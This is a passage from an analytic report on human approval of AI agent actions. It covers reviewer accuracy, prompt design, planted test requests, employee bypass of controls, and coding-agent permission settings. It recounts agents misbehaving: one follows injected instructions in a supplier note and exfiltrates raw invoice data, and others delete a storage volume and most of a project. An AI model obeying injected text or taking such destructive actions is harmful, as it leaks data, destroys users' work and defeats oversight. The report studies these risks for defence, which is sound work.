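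But Yan found no benefit from fewer prompts alone. In one group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left participants with ten decisions, including all seven overreaching actions. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than participants who decided on all 18 actions. A group that set its own standing rules saw about 11 prompts and blocked about 20 percentage points less than those who saw everything, mostly because its members approved overreaching actions when asked. Some of that group were recruited later, so the comparison isn't fully random. The session was also short, and participants who saw every prompt spent less than two and a half minutes on them, so fatigue had little time to build up. Cutting requests probably helps more when people face dozens or hundreds of them, as engineers often do.

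The content of the approval prompt may matter more. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products are just a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and linked 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when reviewers get more information. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request alone gives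 the reviewer no reason to refuse.

Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them on malicious requests. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
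| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. The last change, stating in a sentence that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, might have had no effect. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 with or without that sentence.

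The stated consequence also has to be correct, because a reviewer who relies on a confident but mistaken summary could do worse than one who has to read the log. Hossain and colleagues take the consequence from software that records what the agent did, never from the agent's own account. In a separate test, that software recognised 107 of 120 violations.

A better prompt can cost more than it saves. In the worked example, where 0.2% of actions are harmful, raising the catch rate from 45% to 76% on an $8,000 refund would prevent about $4.90 of expected loss per request. The extra 17 seconds of reading would cost about 50 cents. But reviewers with the fullest prompt also refused about six more harmless requests per hundred, which adds $5.80 per request if each wrong refusal costs $100. The change would save money overall only for actions that could lose more than about $10,000. The difference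 in wrong refusals comes from just seven decisions, so it may be chance, but when dangerous actions are rare, an organisation can't judge a new prompt by its catch rate alone.

Reviewers can also approve plans, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with them. A plan shows the reviewer what the agent intends, which is harder to work out from twenty separate commands. If the engineer's agent had listed "delete orders-old" in a plan for the whole clean-up, she would have had one clear chance to ask who uses it. However, none of these studies measured how many dangerous plans people catch, and a plan can't include what the agent decides later. The agent at PocketOS deleted the storage volume after it ran into an unexpected credential problem, so a plan approved that morning probably wouldn't have included the deletion. Approval of a plan should therefore cover only the actions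 it names, and any other high-impact action should still need its own approval.

An organisation can plant test requests to measure how often approvers catch dangerous actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends placing known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the overseer notices them. At an approval gate, this would mean occasionally inserting a dangerous request that can't run even if it is approved, as Anthropic did. Neither the approval rate nor the number of incidents measures the catch rate directly.

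If reviewers catch about 60% of test requests, an organisation needs roughly 100 tests to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. A team that handles 40 requests a day, including one planted test, would need about five months to run that many. The tests should also be as subtle as real mistakes, because catching an obvious command to wipe a server is little evidence that reviewers would catch a subtle mistake like the one with report.csv.

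Planted requests may improve attention as well as measure it. Planting one dangerous request a day among 40 makes such requests more than ten times as common as they would be at a real rate of 0.2%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* points out that test items can change how common the rare case seems to reviewers even when the real data stay the same. However, approvers may start refusing harmless requests or treat the tests as a trap set by management. Using the results to adjust workloads and prompts rather than to rank people should make that less likely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

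*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how AI monitors at the companies that build the most advanced models review most AI research work and pass possible problems to people. It found that nobody had run, or at least published, a comparable test of how many of those problems the people catch.

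## Do slow approvals cause staff to go around the control?

A reviewer can refuse only the requests that reach her, so however carefully she reads, she can't stop people who go around her.

Slow approvals probably make staff more likely to go around the control. People who bypass controls often mention the wait, and online workers in one experiment cut more corners when software kept them waiting. But apparently nobody has changed how long a real approval takes and then counted how many people went around it. Staff also have other reasons to bypass a control, so an organisation can't yet tell how much bypassing it would prevent by answering faster.

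### Ways around an approval

Some kinds of bypass leave no trace in the approval log, while others look like ordinary approvals.

| What people do | Example | What the approval log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Use an unapproved tool | Paste company data into a personal AI account | Nothing |
| Borrow access | Delete the database under a colleague's login | Nothing, or a request still waiting |
| Reuse an approval | Use a key issued for one clean-up on the next one | One valid approval |
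| Call it an emergency | Mark a routine change as urgent | A fast-tracked approval |
| Split it | Make four refunds of $2,000 instead of one of $8,000 | Nothing, if each is below the limit |
| Misdescribe it | Call a live database a test copy | An ordinary approval |
| Give the work up | Leave the unused database running | A withdrawn request, or nothing |

Some US doctors have misdescribed patients' conditions to get insurers to pay. Insurance Journal (2000) reported a survey of 720 physicians about tactics such as exaggerating how ill a patient was or reporting symptoms that didn't exist. In the previous year, 39% had used at least one of these tactics, and more than a quarter thought that manipulating the rules was necessary for good care. The insurer still reviews such a claim, but it relies on a false description, as does an approver who reads "test copy" on a request to delete a live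 database.

An interview study, *The protected antimicrobial process in a University Teaching Hospital*, describes how staff reused approvals. The pharmacy restricted certain antibiotics, and a doctor had to complete a form to obtain them for a patient. Once a ward had a supply for one patient, staff sometimes gave it to another without going back to the pharmacy. A pharmacist said the second patient could be on the wrong drug for a day or more. An access key can be reused in the same way if it still works after the job it was issued for.

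Staff who give up the work break no rule, so they aren't really bypassing the control, but this can be the most harmful response. An organisation that looks only for broken rules would miss it. Economists estimate, for example, that billing problems cost US physicians 17% of their revenue from Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, compared with 3% for commercial insurers. They followed physicians who moved and practices that operated in more than one state, and found that physicians were more likely to turn Medicaid patients away where billing was harder.

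*Laissez-faire File Sharing* (Johnson, Bellovin and colleagues, 2009) argues that bypassing can also leave an organisation worse off than a looser rule would. An employee who can't share a file through the official system may email it instead, and the organisation can no longer track who opens it. The paper also cites a public database in which stolen laptops accounted for 116 of the 570 data breaches recorded for 2008. However, nobody knows how many of those laptops held data because of a restrictive access rule, since people also carry files for convenience.

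### The compliance budget

Employees who go around a control often have nothing against security. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham explain this with the "compliance budget", the limited effort people will make for security even when they gain nothing from it personally. Every password change, training course and approval form uses up part of this budget, and once it runs out, people look for an easier way to get their work done.

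Suppose an engineer will put up with about two hours of security work a week. Logins, updates and a training course take 90 minutes, and she fills in two 15-minute approval forms without complaint. Later that week, her agent needs a third approval. The form is no longer than the others, but she has already reached her limit, so she borrows a colleague's access instead.

If she had weighed only the trouble of asking against the trouble of bypassing, she would have treated all three requests alike. The compliance budget therefore implies that an organisation might reduce bypassing by scrapping a pointless training course, even if approvals get no faster.

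A wait uses up the budget only if it burdens the person waiting. That burden includes lost time, checking whether an answer has arrived, and returning to work they had put aside.

The model is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the limit directly. Whether the engineer bypasses the third approval or the sixth, we can say that she had just reached her limit. Interviews show that workarounds are common but not where the limit lies. For example, Johnson and colleagues cite interviews with 17 employees of HP Labs and Merrill Lynch, all of whom said they used USB memory sticks, which are easy to lose. A proper test would give some employees extra security work unrelated to approvals and see whether this made them bypass more approvals.

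### What 118 employees did about missing access

*Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational* (Bartsch, 2012) gives the most detailed account of what people do while they wait. It analyses interviews with 118 managers and staff at a European multinational company. They were asked about security rules in general and how these affected their work, and 75 of them brought up problems with access rights. The study long predates AI agents, and getting access to a system is closer to use approval than to action approval.

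Bartsch picked out 540 passages and recorded the problem in each, with any cause or effect the interviewee gave. The most common direct complaint, with 40 mentions, was that people lacked a permission they needed. Of these, 26 were about access to a website, such as a technical forum that the company had blocked.

Interviewees described problems with getting permissions changed, including the effort of asking (15 mentions), the wait (14) and unclear or ineffective procedures (13). One said teams shared passwords because "it can take so long, months, to get something through". Others didn't know whom to ask, or who had to approve a request for a shared folder.

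The interviews contain 58 mentions of people circumventing the controls. The most common method, with 21 mentions, was sharing a password. In another 12, people sent a document by email or on a disc instead of getting the recipient access to it, and in six they used their own phone or home computer. Some renamed an email attachment to get it past a filter. In one mention, teams kept spare accounts ready so that new temporary staff could start without waiting for their own permissions.

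One interviewee explained that people who needed access urgently would request it, then use someone else's password until their own came through. The company's records would show a request, a wait and an approval, as the rules required, even though the person had been using the system the whole time. An organisation that looks only for missing approvals would not find this.

The interviewees described a high level of compliance in the company, and many felt uneasy about breaking rules. That fits the compliance budget, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that people follow rules until one stops their work.

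Bartsch also compared two of the company's systems for sharing documents. Employees requested access to a SharePoint site by clicking a link that emailed a person responsible for the site. For a shared folder, they filled in a form that both their line manager and the person responsible for the folder had to approve.

| Mentions in the interviews | SharePoint sites | Shared folders |
|---|---|---|
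| Long waits for a change | 2 | 7 |
| Circumvention | 8 | 13 |
| All problems and effects linked to procedures | 29 | 59 |
| All problems and effects linked to decisions | 23 | 9 |

The system with more complaints about waiting also had more mentions of circumvention, as we would expect if delay leads to bypass. But SharePoint had eight mentions of circumvention and only two complaints about waiting, so people seem to have had other reasons for going around it. SharePoint's local approvers also made more questionable decisions, and when one didn't reply, employees had nobody to chase, whereas the slower form at least gave them a request number.

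These counts don't measure how often anything happened. Bartsch warns that they are not representative and that the way people came to take part may have skewed the sample. Nobody measured how long people waited. It is also unclear how many people used each system, and a system with twice as many users would attract more complaints even if it were no worse.

Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *How Users Bypass Access Control*, blame the company's problems largely on the procedures for changing permissions and on how people made those decisions. The interviews support this as an account of what employees believed, but they are weaker evidence of what would have happened with faster approvals, because an employee explaining why she shared a password has an obvious reason to blame slow approvals.

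### What the AI surveys measured

Two surveys from 2026 asked about AI directly. Companies that sell software for controlling its use paid for both.

City AM's *Controlling the sprawl of shadow AI* reports that 57% of workers find the approval process too slow or difficult, 49% say approved tools don't meet their needs, and 78% use unapproved tools because their team already does. The figures come from *AI Agents at Work 2026* by Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions. Okta commissioned the research firm Apprize360 to survey 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries in March 2026.

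The most common reason, at 80%, was that employees found it easier to use their own accounts. City AM reports this as "faster and easier", which makes speed look more important than it does in Okta's report. Only 6% said they hadn't known they needed approval.

The 57% is hard to interpret because "too slow or difficult" combines two complaints. An employee who got a same-day answer after completing a 12-page form could agree with it. Okta also doesn't say which respondents the percentages cover. They probably cover only the 52% of workers who had used unapproved tools, or about 256 people, so the 57% would represent roughly 146.

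The five percentages add up to 270%, so most people must have given several reasons. If 57% blamed the approval process and 80% found their own accounts easier, at least 37% must have said both. That means at least about two-thirds of those who blamed the process had another reason that faster approval wouldn't remove.

Okta asked whether people had ever used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from their IT or security team. Someone whose employer had no rule about AI could truthfully say yes, so even the 52% figure does not measure bypass. The 24% who used unapproved tools regularly are a better guide to habits, but that figure has the same problem.

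The other survey, reported in *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (Kutch, 2026), asked 548 directors, vice presidents and senior executives at US companies with at least 500 employees what their staff do. The research firm Centiment ran the survey in May for Zapier, which sells automation software. Of the respondents, 52% said bypassing was widespread in their organisation, and another 27% said it was confined to particular teams.

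The 79% is the share of managers who believe that some of their employees work around governance. The figure could be that high even if only one employee in a hundred did so at most companies. Kutch describes employees as doing this "to deploy or modify AI-powered workflows faster". If the question used similar words, managers could hardly report the workarounds without also agreeing that speed was the reason.

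Managers at companies with 5,000 or more employees reported less bypassing (64%) than those at smaller companies (81% to 82%). Slow approvals should be most common in the largest companies, so if delay were the main cause, we would expect managers there to report the most bypassing. Kutch suggests that senior people in large companies may not see what goes on. That may well be right, but if managers' answers depend on what they can see, the other percentages are in doubt too.

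By contrast, 95% of the executives Okta surveyed two months before Zapier's survey were confident that employees used AI responsibly. The two groups worked in different countries and answered different questions, and an executive might consider some workarounds responsible. Still, neither group's impressions are a sound basis for estimating how many people bypass an approval.

### Emergency labels and amounts just below the limit

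Records of what people did avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to admit to anything. They can still be ambiguous.

Many companies have a faster procedure for emergency changes, which gives staff a reason to call an ordinary change an emergency. In the FCA's review of technology changes at British financial firms in 2019, emergency changes made up 3% to 5% of the total, or more than 33,000. At some firms the share was almost 20%, perhaps because staff had learned that only emergency changes were approved quickly.

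But the FCA found a link between emergency changes and old technology. Old systems break more often and need more urgent repairs, so a firm with many of them would have a high share of emergencies even if everyone used the label honestly. Both explanations could apply, since a firm with fragile systems may add slower approvals to protect them.

About 1.5% of emergency changes caused a new incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. We might expect a higher rate if firms were rushing through real emergencies, so many of these changes could have been ordinary ones labelled as emergencies. But the FCA suggests that staff may instead have been especially careful, or that an incident may already have been open for the fault they were fixing, in which case they would not have recorded a new one.

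A firm could use its own records to check how many emergency changes had a matching fault report from before the request, and whether the share of emergency changes rises when ordinary approvals get slower. A rise in emergency changes without a matching rise in faults would be good evidence that staff were using the label to avoid the wait.

Split requests instead show up as a pile-up of amounts just below the approval limit. Suppose a shop requires approval for refunds over $1,000. Its records show about 40 refunds in each $100 band up to $900, then 95 between $900 and $1,000, and only eight between $1,000 and $1,100. Without the limit, the numbers would probably fall gradually as the amounts rose. Economists call this kind of pile-up "bunching" and use it to study how people respond to tax thresholds and similar rules.

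Bunching can occur without anyone splitting a refund. A worker might offer a customer $990 instead of $1,010 to avoid the form, which costs the customer $20 but breaks no rule. Several refunds to one customer on the same day would be stronger evidence of splitting. The shop could also move the limit to $1,500. If the pile-up moved with it, that would rule out causes unrelated to the limit, such as a popular product priced at $950.

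Even then, the shop would only know that people avoid approval. They might dislike the wait, the form or the chance of a refusal. To link the pile-up to delay, the shop would have to compare weeks with slow approvals to weeks with fast ones.

### Is it really the delay?

Staff may go around a control because the approved tool is poor. If the company's own AI service can't read spreadsheets, an employee who needs to analyse one will be tempted to use another service, however quickly the company answers requests. In Okta's survey, 49% said that approved tools didn't meet their needs, which suggests that this is common. Slow approvals can add to the problem by leaving staff with a poor tool while they wait for a better one.

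Habit within a team is another possible cause, and 78% of Okta's respondents mentioned it. The habit may have begun with a slow approval. For example, one person might share a password during a long wait, her colleagues see that nothing bad happens, and a year later new staff learn the password on their first day. Delay would then have caused the bypass, but faster approvals might not end it. If staff were still bypassing the control a month after approvals sped up, that wouldn't show that delay never mattered.

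Not knowing the rules seems to matter less, at least for shadow AI, since only 6% said they hadn't known they needed approval. But people can know that a rule exists without knowing how to follow it. In Okta's survey, 65% of executives called their company's AI policies "very clear", compared with 43% of workers. *Governing Shadow Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Semionovas, 2026) found a similar gap in ten interviews at six organisations. Managers often said approval processes were in place, while employees found them unclear, hard to locate or remote from their daily work. An employee who can't find the form may say approval is slow without ever having requested it.

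People may also avoid asking because they expect a refusal. That could explain much of what Bartsch found, since the most common complaint was a missing permission. An employee who thinks the company will never unblock a forum has no reason to ask, and getting the refusal faster wouldn't help her.

A mail survey of another 1,617 US physicians provides some evidence that separates the effect of delay from that of expected refusal. Researchers asked them what they would do if an insurer refused to cover care that a patient needed. Most (77%) said they would appeal, 12% would accept the decision, and 11% would misrepresent the facts to get the care covered. The researchers compared cases that differed in how long an appeal would take, how likely it was to succeed, and how ill the patient was.

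Physicians were more willing to misrepresent the facts when an appeal took longer, when it was less likely to succeed, and when the illness was more serious. The length of the appeal had only a small effect, and seriousness had a much stronger statistical link to their choices. If the same is true of AI approvals, people are most likely to force through the requests they consider important, and a slow queue makes them somewhat more likely to do so. But these physicians were only describing what they would do in a survey, where choosing to lie had no consequences.

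Egelman, Molnar and colleagues measured behaviour instead in *Please Continue to Hold*. In 2010, they hired 800 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each earned 11 cents for counting how often the word "said" appears in ten pages of James Joyce's *Ulysses*. The researchers divided them at random into eight groups, and in seven the software made people wait ten seconds before each new page. Anyone who submitted an answer without going through all ten pages counted as a cheat.

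| What the worker saw | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| No wait between pages | 12.6% |
| A wait labelled "Loading" | 26.4% |
| A wait labelled "Performing security scan" | 28.7% |
| The same label, after a warning about viruses in documents | 17.5% |
| The virus warning, but a wait labelled "Adjusting document width" | 24.0% |

The other three groups also waited for reasons unrelated to security, and between 26.9% and 29.5% of them cheated. So a total wait of about a minute and a half roughly doubled the cheating rate. Some people submitted an answer without opening the document, so they never experienced the waits between pages. Excluding them lowers the rates to about 10% with no wait and 23% with "Loading", but the ratio stays much the same.

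The explanation seems to have helped, but only when it was specific and matched the wait. A vague reference to security made no visible difference. The evidence for the full explanation is weaker than the table suggests, because that group had only 103 people. Its rate of 17.5% is clearly lower than the 27% for the six other waiting groups combined, but it is too imprecise to show that a good explanation cancels the effect of the wait. Egelman and colleagues also couldn't count workers who abandoned the task without submitting anything. If the waits drove away the least patient people, delay affects behaviour more than the experiment measured.

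This task differs greatly from an approval gate. The workers waited for software rather than a person, and they had no job to lose. They also cheated by skipping the work, whereas an employee who borrows a password skips the control so that she can do the work. But the experiment does show that delay can cause people to cut corners even when nobody can refuse them, the tool is otherwise the same, and no colleagues set an example. It therefore rules out the main alternative explanations, which no survey can do.

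Delay is therefore probably one of several causes of bypass. It should matter most when a person needs something urgently or only for a short time and has an easy alternative, such as a colleague's password. Most of this evidence is about access to systems and tools. With action approvals, the wait lasts minutes and the person already has the tool. The effect there could be smaller because there is less delay to avoid, or larger because the requests come so often.

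### How to measure the effect of delay

An organisation with many teams could settle much of this with an experiment. It would choose half the teams at random and add approvers to cut their approval time from, say, eight hours to one. The rules, form and tools would stay the same for everyone. No team would wait longer than it does now, and the remaining teams could get faster approvals after the experiment.

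Speeding up individual requests at random instead would be a mistake, because people decide whether to ask for approval based on how long they expect to wait. The organisation would have to tell the chosen teams about the faster service and keep it up for months, long enough for their habits to change.

Bypasses are hard to count because most of them don't appear in the approval log. The organisation would have to compare activity in its systems with what approvers had agreed to. Bypasses would include a database deleted without a matching approval, an emergency change made when there was no fault to fix, and an account logged in from two places at once. An anonymous survey could help find personal AI accounts, which leave no trace in company systems. The organisation should also record how many requests people withdraw or never make, since otherwise it could mistake giving up for compliance.

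To detect a fall in bypass from 10% of high-impact actions to 5%, the experiment would need about 435 actions in each half if every action were independent. People on the same team share habits, so the actions wouldn't be independent. With 50 actions per team and a modest similarity within teams (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), each half would need about 1,500 actions, or 30 teams. A large bank could run an experiment of that size, but a small company could not.

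The organisation would also have to use planted requests to check that approvers hadn't become faster by reading less. Fewer bypasses wouldn't be worth it if approvers approved dangerous actions more often.

Smaller organisations could get some evidence from cancelled approval meetings. If a committee approves changes every Monday and a public holiday cancels one meeting, everyone waits an extra week for reasons unrelated to their requests. The organisation could compare emergency changes and unapproved actions in that week with those in an ordinary week. Because people may also do less work around a holiday, it should measure these as a share of all changes and check whether teams that don't depend on the committee show the same pattern.

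## What do users of coding agents do when they are asked for approval too often?

Developers who tire of approving a coding agent's actions usually change a setting so that it asks less often, and the agent's maker can count how many people do this. According to Anthropic's figures from mid-2026, about half of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line had given it a standing permission for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

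These counts show what people did but not why. A developer may switch prompts off because the agent keeps waiting for her, because there are too many of them, or because they don't contain useful information.

### What a prompt costs

An approval prompt takes a few seconds to answer, but the agent does nothing until someone looks at the screen. Most of the lost time is therefore the number of prompts multiplied by the average wait.

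*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports on 50 working sessions collected from six developers at two companies, in which the agents made 1,435 tool calls, or about 29 per session. At that rate, a developer with five sessions a day would see about 144 prompts if the software asked about every call. Answering them at five seconds each would take her 12 minutes, but if she took a minute on average to notice each one, the agent would be idle for another 2.4 hours.

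The researchers counted only 291 calls that went beyond what the developer had already authorised. The other four-fifths of the prompts would have required her to approve something she had already allowed.

A user can shorten the wait for approval by watching the agent, but then she can't do much else. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one practitioner says this defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". The problem gets worse when engineers run several agents at once and have to switch between approval prompts, according to *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026), a post from the maker of Cursor.

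A coding agent's approval prompt normally goes to the person using the agent, who can end the wait by answering it. Data from coding agents is therefore weak evidence of what people do when they have to wait for somebody else, as they do with a change committee or an access form.

### What Anthropic counted

Claude Code users can avoid approval prompts in two main ways. They can give standing permission for certain kinds of commands or choose a setting that skips ordinary prompts. Anthropic published figures on both in August 2026.

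| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a standing permission for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever switched prompts off, or chosen not to be asked again about a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began with prompts off | 25% |

Many of the standing permissions were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program that runs whatever script it receives. Permission to run an interpreter covers even a script that deletes every file in a folder, so in practice it allows almost anything. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a permission. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a permission wrote a broad one. If they are shares of only those who wrote one, about half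 of that group did, which would be 24% of all users.

The 62% is harder to interpret because it includes both developers who once chose not to be asked again about a harmless command and developers who never see a prompt.

The 25% is a share of sessions, so heavy users have more influence on it. If a tenth of users always switched prompts off and each ran three times as many sessions as any other user, they alone would account for 25% of sessions.

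All of these figures predate 14 August, when Anthropic began making its automated reviewer the default on several plans. Before then, the product asked for approval unless the user told it not to. Anthropic published the figures to justify the change, so it had a reason to stress how often people avoid prompts. Still, counting how many people changed a setting requires less interpretation than judging whether an action was harmful.

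### Experience and trust

Experienced users let coding agents run without approvals more often. In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

Fatigue could explain the increase, but so could trust. Anthropic describes a steady accumulation of trust, and adds that some people may have been adjusting the default settings to suit them. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred to work without prompts from the start. The 20% rate among newcomers also suggests that many people switch prompts off well before months of clicking could have tired them.

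Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they are watching it. Anthropic therefore argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That seems right, but it isn't an argument against requiring approval for high-impact actions. If only irreversible actions needed approval, and they made up 0.8% of the developer's 144 daily tool calls, the same share as in Anthropic's sample of agents built by outside developers, she would see about one prompt a day.

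### Other products

GitHub's Copilot command-line tool and Cursor also let users approve a whole session at once or skip approvals entirely, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. Cursor's product announcement, *Agent Sandboxing*, reports that the company had also seen users write standing permissions that were too broad. Haugland writes that a third of requests on supported platforms run in Cursor's sandbox and that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often, but he does not say what share of users turn prompts off.

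Anthropic's percentages may not hold for Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, because their defaults differ. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that Claude Code asked before changing a file in the user's project, while Cursor and Codex made the change without asking. Their users would have had fewer prompts to avoid.

Surveys cover more products, but they rely on self-reports. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, most of whom used several agents, in August and September 2026. They asked about seven kinds of action, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services, so developers were somewhat more careful where a mistake could be worse.

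Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review. They found no sign that standing permissions leave people more attention for the remaining prompts, which is one argument for granting them. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others.

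The sample isn't representative. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid survey site, and discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast.

*Let the Agent Do It?* found a similar mix of habits among 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time, while 22% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. Software that offers standing permission after ten approvals could be making this mistake.

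### What 290 reports of damaged files can show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub's issue pages, where users report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security vulnerabilities. The paper excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

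The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information, so at least six reports involved both.

Weaknesses in the software around the model were a more common cause than user review, contributing to 218 reports. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168. One of the software weaknesses was rules so strict that users turned them off. For example, a Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

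These reports don't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. The 80 reports would mean that 0.8% of sessions with automatic approval led to a report if there were 10,000 such sessions, but fewer than one in a million if there were 100 million. People are also more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a lost draft, and they can't report a stolen password they never notice. Also, 83 of the 290 reports describe a flaw that hadn't been shown to hurt anyone.

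We can't tell from these reports how much risk switching prompts off adds. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that began with prompts off, but two-thirds of the reports concern other products, and many are from earlier years. To compare the risks, we would need the number of incidents and sessions for the same product over the same period, with prompts on and with prompts off.

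### Waiting, frequency and uninformative prompts

The researchers conclude from the reports that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. This conclusion combines two complaints, that there are too many prompts and that they give too little information. People often add a third, that they have to wait. These problems can occur separately and call for different changes.

| Complaint | Example | What would remove it |
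|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The agent stops at 12:05, and she notices at 13:00 | Giving the agent other work until she answers |
| Frequency | She gets sixty prompts in an hour and answers each at once | Asking about fewer actions |
| Uninformative prompts | She sees the name of a script but not what it does | Showing the effect of the action |

Waiting time and prompt frequency are the hardest to separate, because every prompt adds a wait. Ten prompts that wait ten minutes each delay the agent as much as a hundred that wait one minute each, but the hundred interrupt the developer ten times as often. Anthropic's counts of settings can't show whether a developer was trying to avoid the delays or the interruptions.

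The strongest evidence is about uninformative prompts. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers made the same number of decisions whichever prompt they saw, but they refused more of the dangerous requests when the prompt gave them more facts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment because careful developers may both inspect diffs and review actions closely. Neither study tested whether more informative prompts make people less likely to switch prompts off.

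The evidence that frequent approval requests make users less careful is mixed. Anthropic says that the more approvals users see, the less attention they pay to each. Its paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but they missed most of them early on too.

Yan's experiment also suggests that the way prompts are reduced matters. Participants who had first written their own standing rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among participants who saw every action. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, but this doesn't seem to explain their weaker protection overall, because rule-writers among the initial randomised participants still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger.

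None of these studies varied how long the agent waited for an answer. The closest evidence is still the experiment in which online workers cut more corners when software made them wait, but those workers weren't supervising an agent.

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. They may take plans more seriously because they see them less often or because plans give them more information, so this comparison doesn't show whether the frequency of requests affects how carefully people review them.

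### When switching prompts off is not a bypass

Some people who turn approval prompts off do so sensibly. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an unofficial guide, recommends turning them off only in isolated containers or virtual machines that can be deleted afterwards.

The 25% figure in Anthropic's announcement shouldn't be read as a bypass rate, because some of those sessions may not have broken any rule. Suppose an engineer gives her agent a copy of some code in a virtual machine with no passwords and no network connection. The worst the agent can do is ruin the copy, so approving each command would protect almost nothing. If her employer's rules let her skip approval there, she hasn't bypassed anything. Someone working on a hobby project at home has no employer's rule to break, though he can still lose his files. The announcement doesn't report how many of the sessions were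 like these.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

However, isolation protects only what the agent can't reach. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the study of 290 reports, 42% involved harm outside the project, such as to system files or the user's other documents, and good isolation could have prevented much of it. Isolation would do less to protect the project's own files unless the agent was working on a copy. It also wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database if the agent had kept its network connection and access token, because the deletion happened on the cloud provider's servers.

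A sandbox that doesn't suit the work can also bring back frequent approval requests. The same study links 41 reports to sandboxes that were too strict for ordinary work, too loose to protect the files inside them, or both. When a sandbox blocks a test or a build, many agents offer to run the command again outside it, and the study found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off.

To find out whether its developers are bypassing approval, an organisation therefore needs to know what each agent could reach while the prompts were off. An agent with a working password to the live database is outside the approval control even if it never uses the password. Checking afterwards requires a record of the agent's actions, and only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited those actions.

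## What shortens the wait without giving up the control?

Hiring more approvers shortens the wait, but arranging the work so that fewer actions need human approval can often shorten it more. Some actions then go ahead without human review, so something else has to limit the damage when one goes wrong.

### Approving routine work in advance

IT departments approve some routine changes as a class and call them "standard changes." Someone examines the procedure once, and staff then follow it without asking again. This standing permission has conditions that the blanket permissions in many Claude Code settings files lack.

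Suppose the online shop's agent makes 60 small refunds a day, averaging $40. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes three hours. The shop could instead pre-approve refunds under $100 that go back to the original card for a returned order, up to a total of $3,000 a day. Refunds beyond that total would wait for a person, so a fault that made the agent refund everyone would soon show up as a queue.

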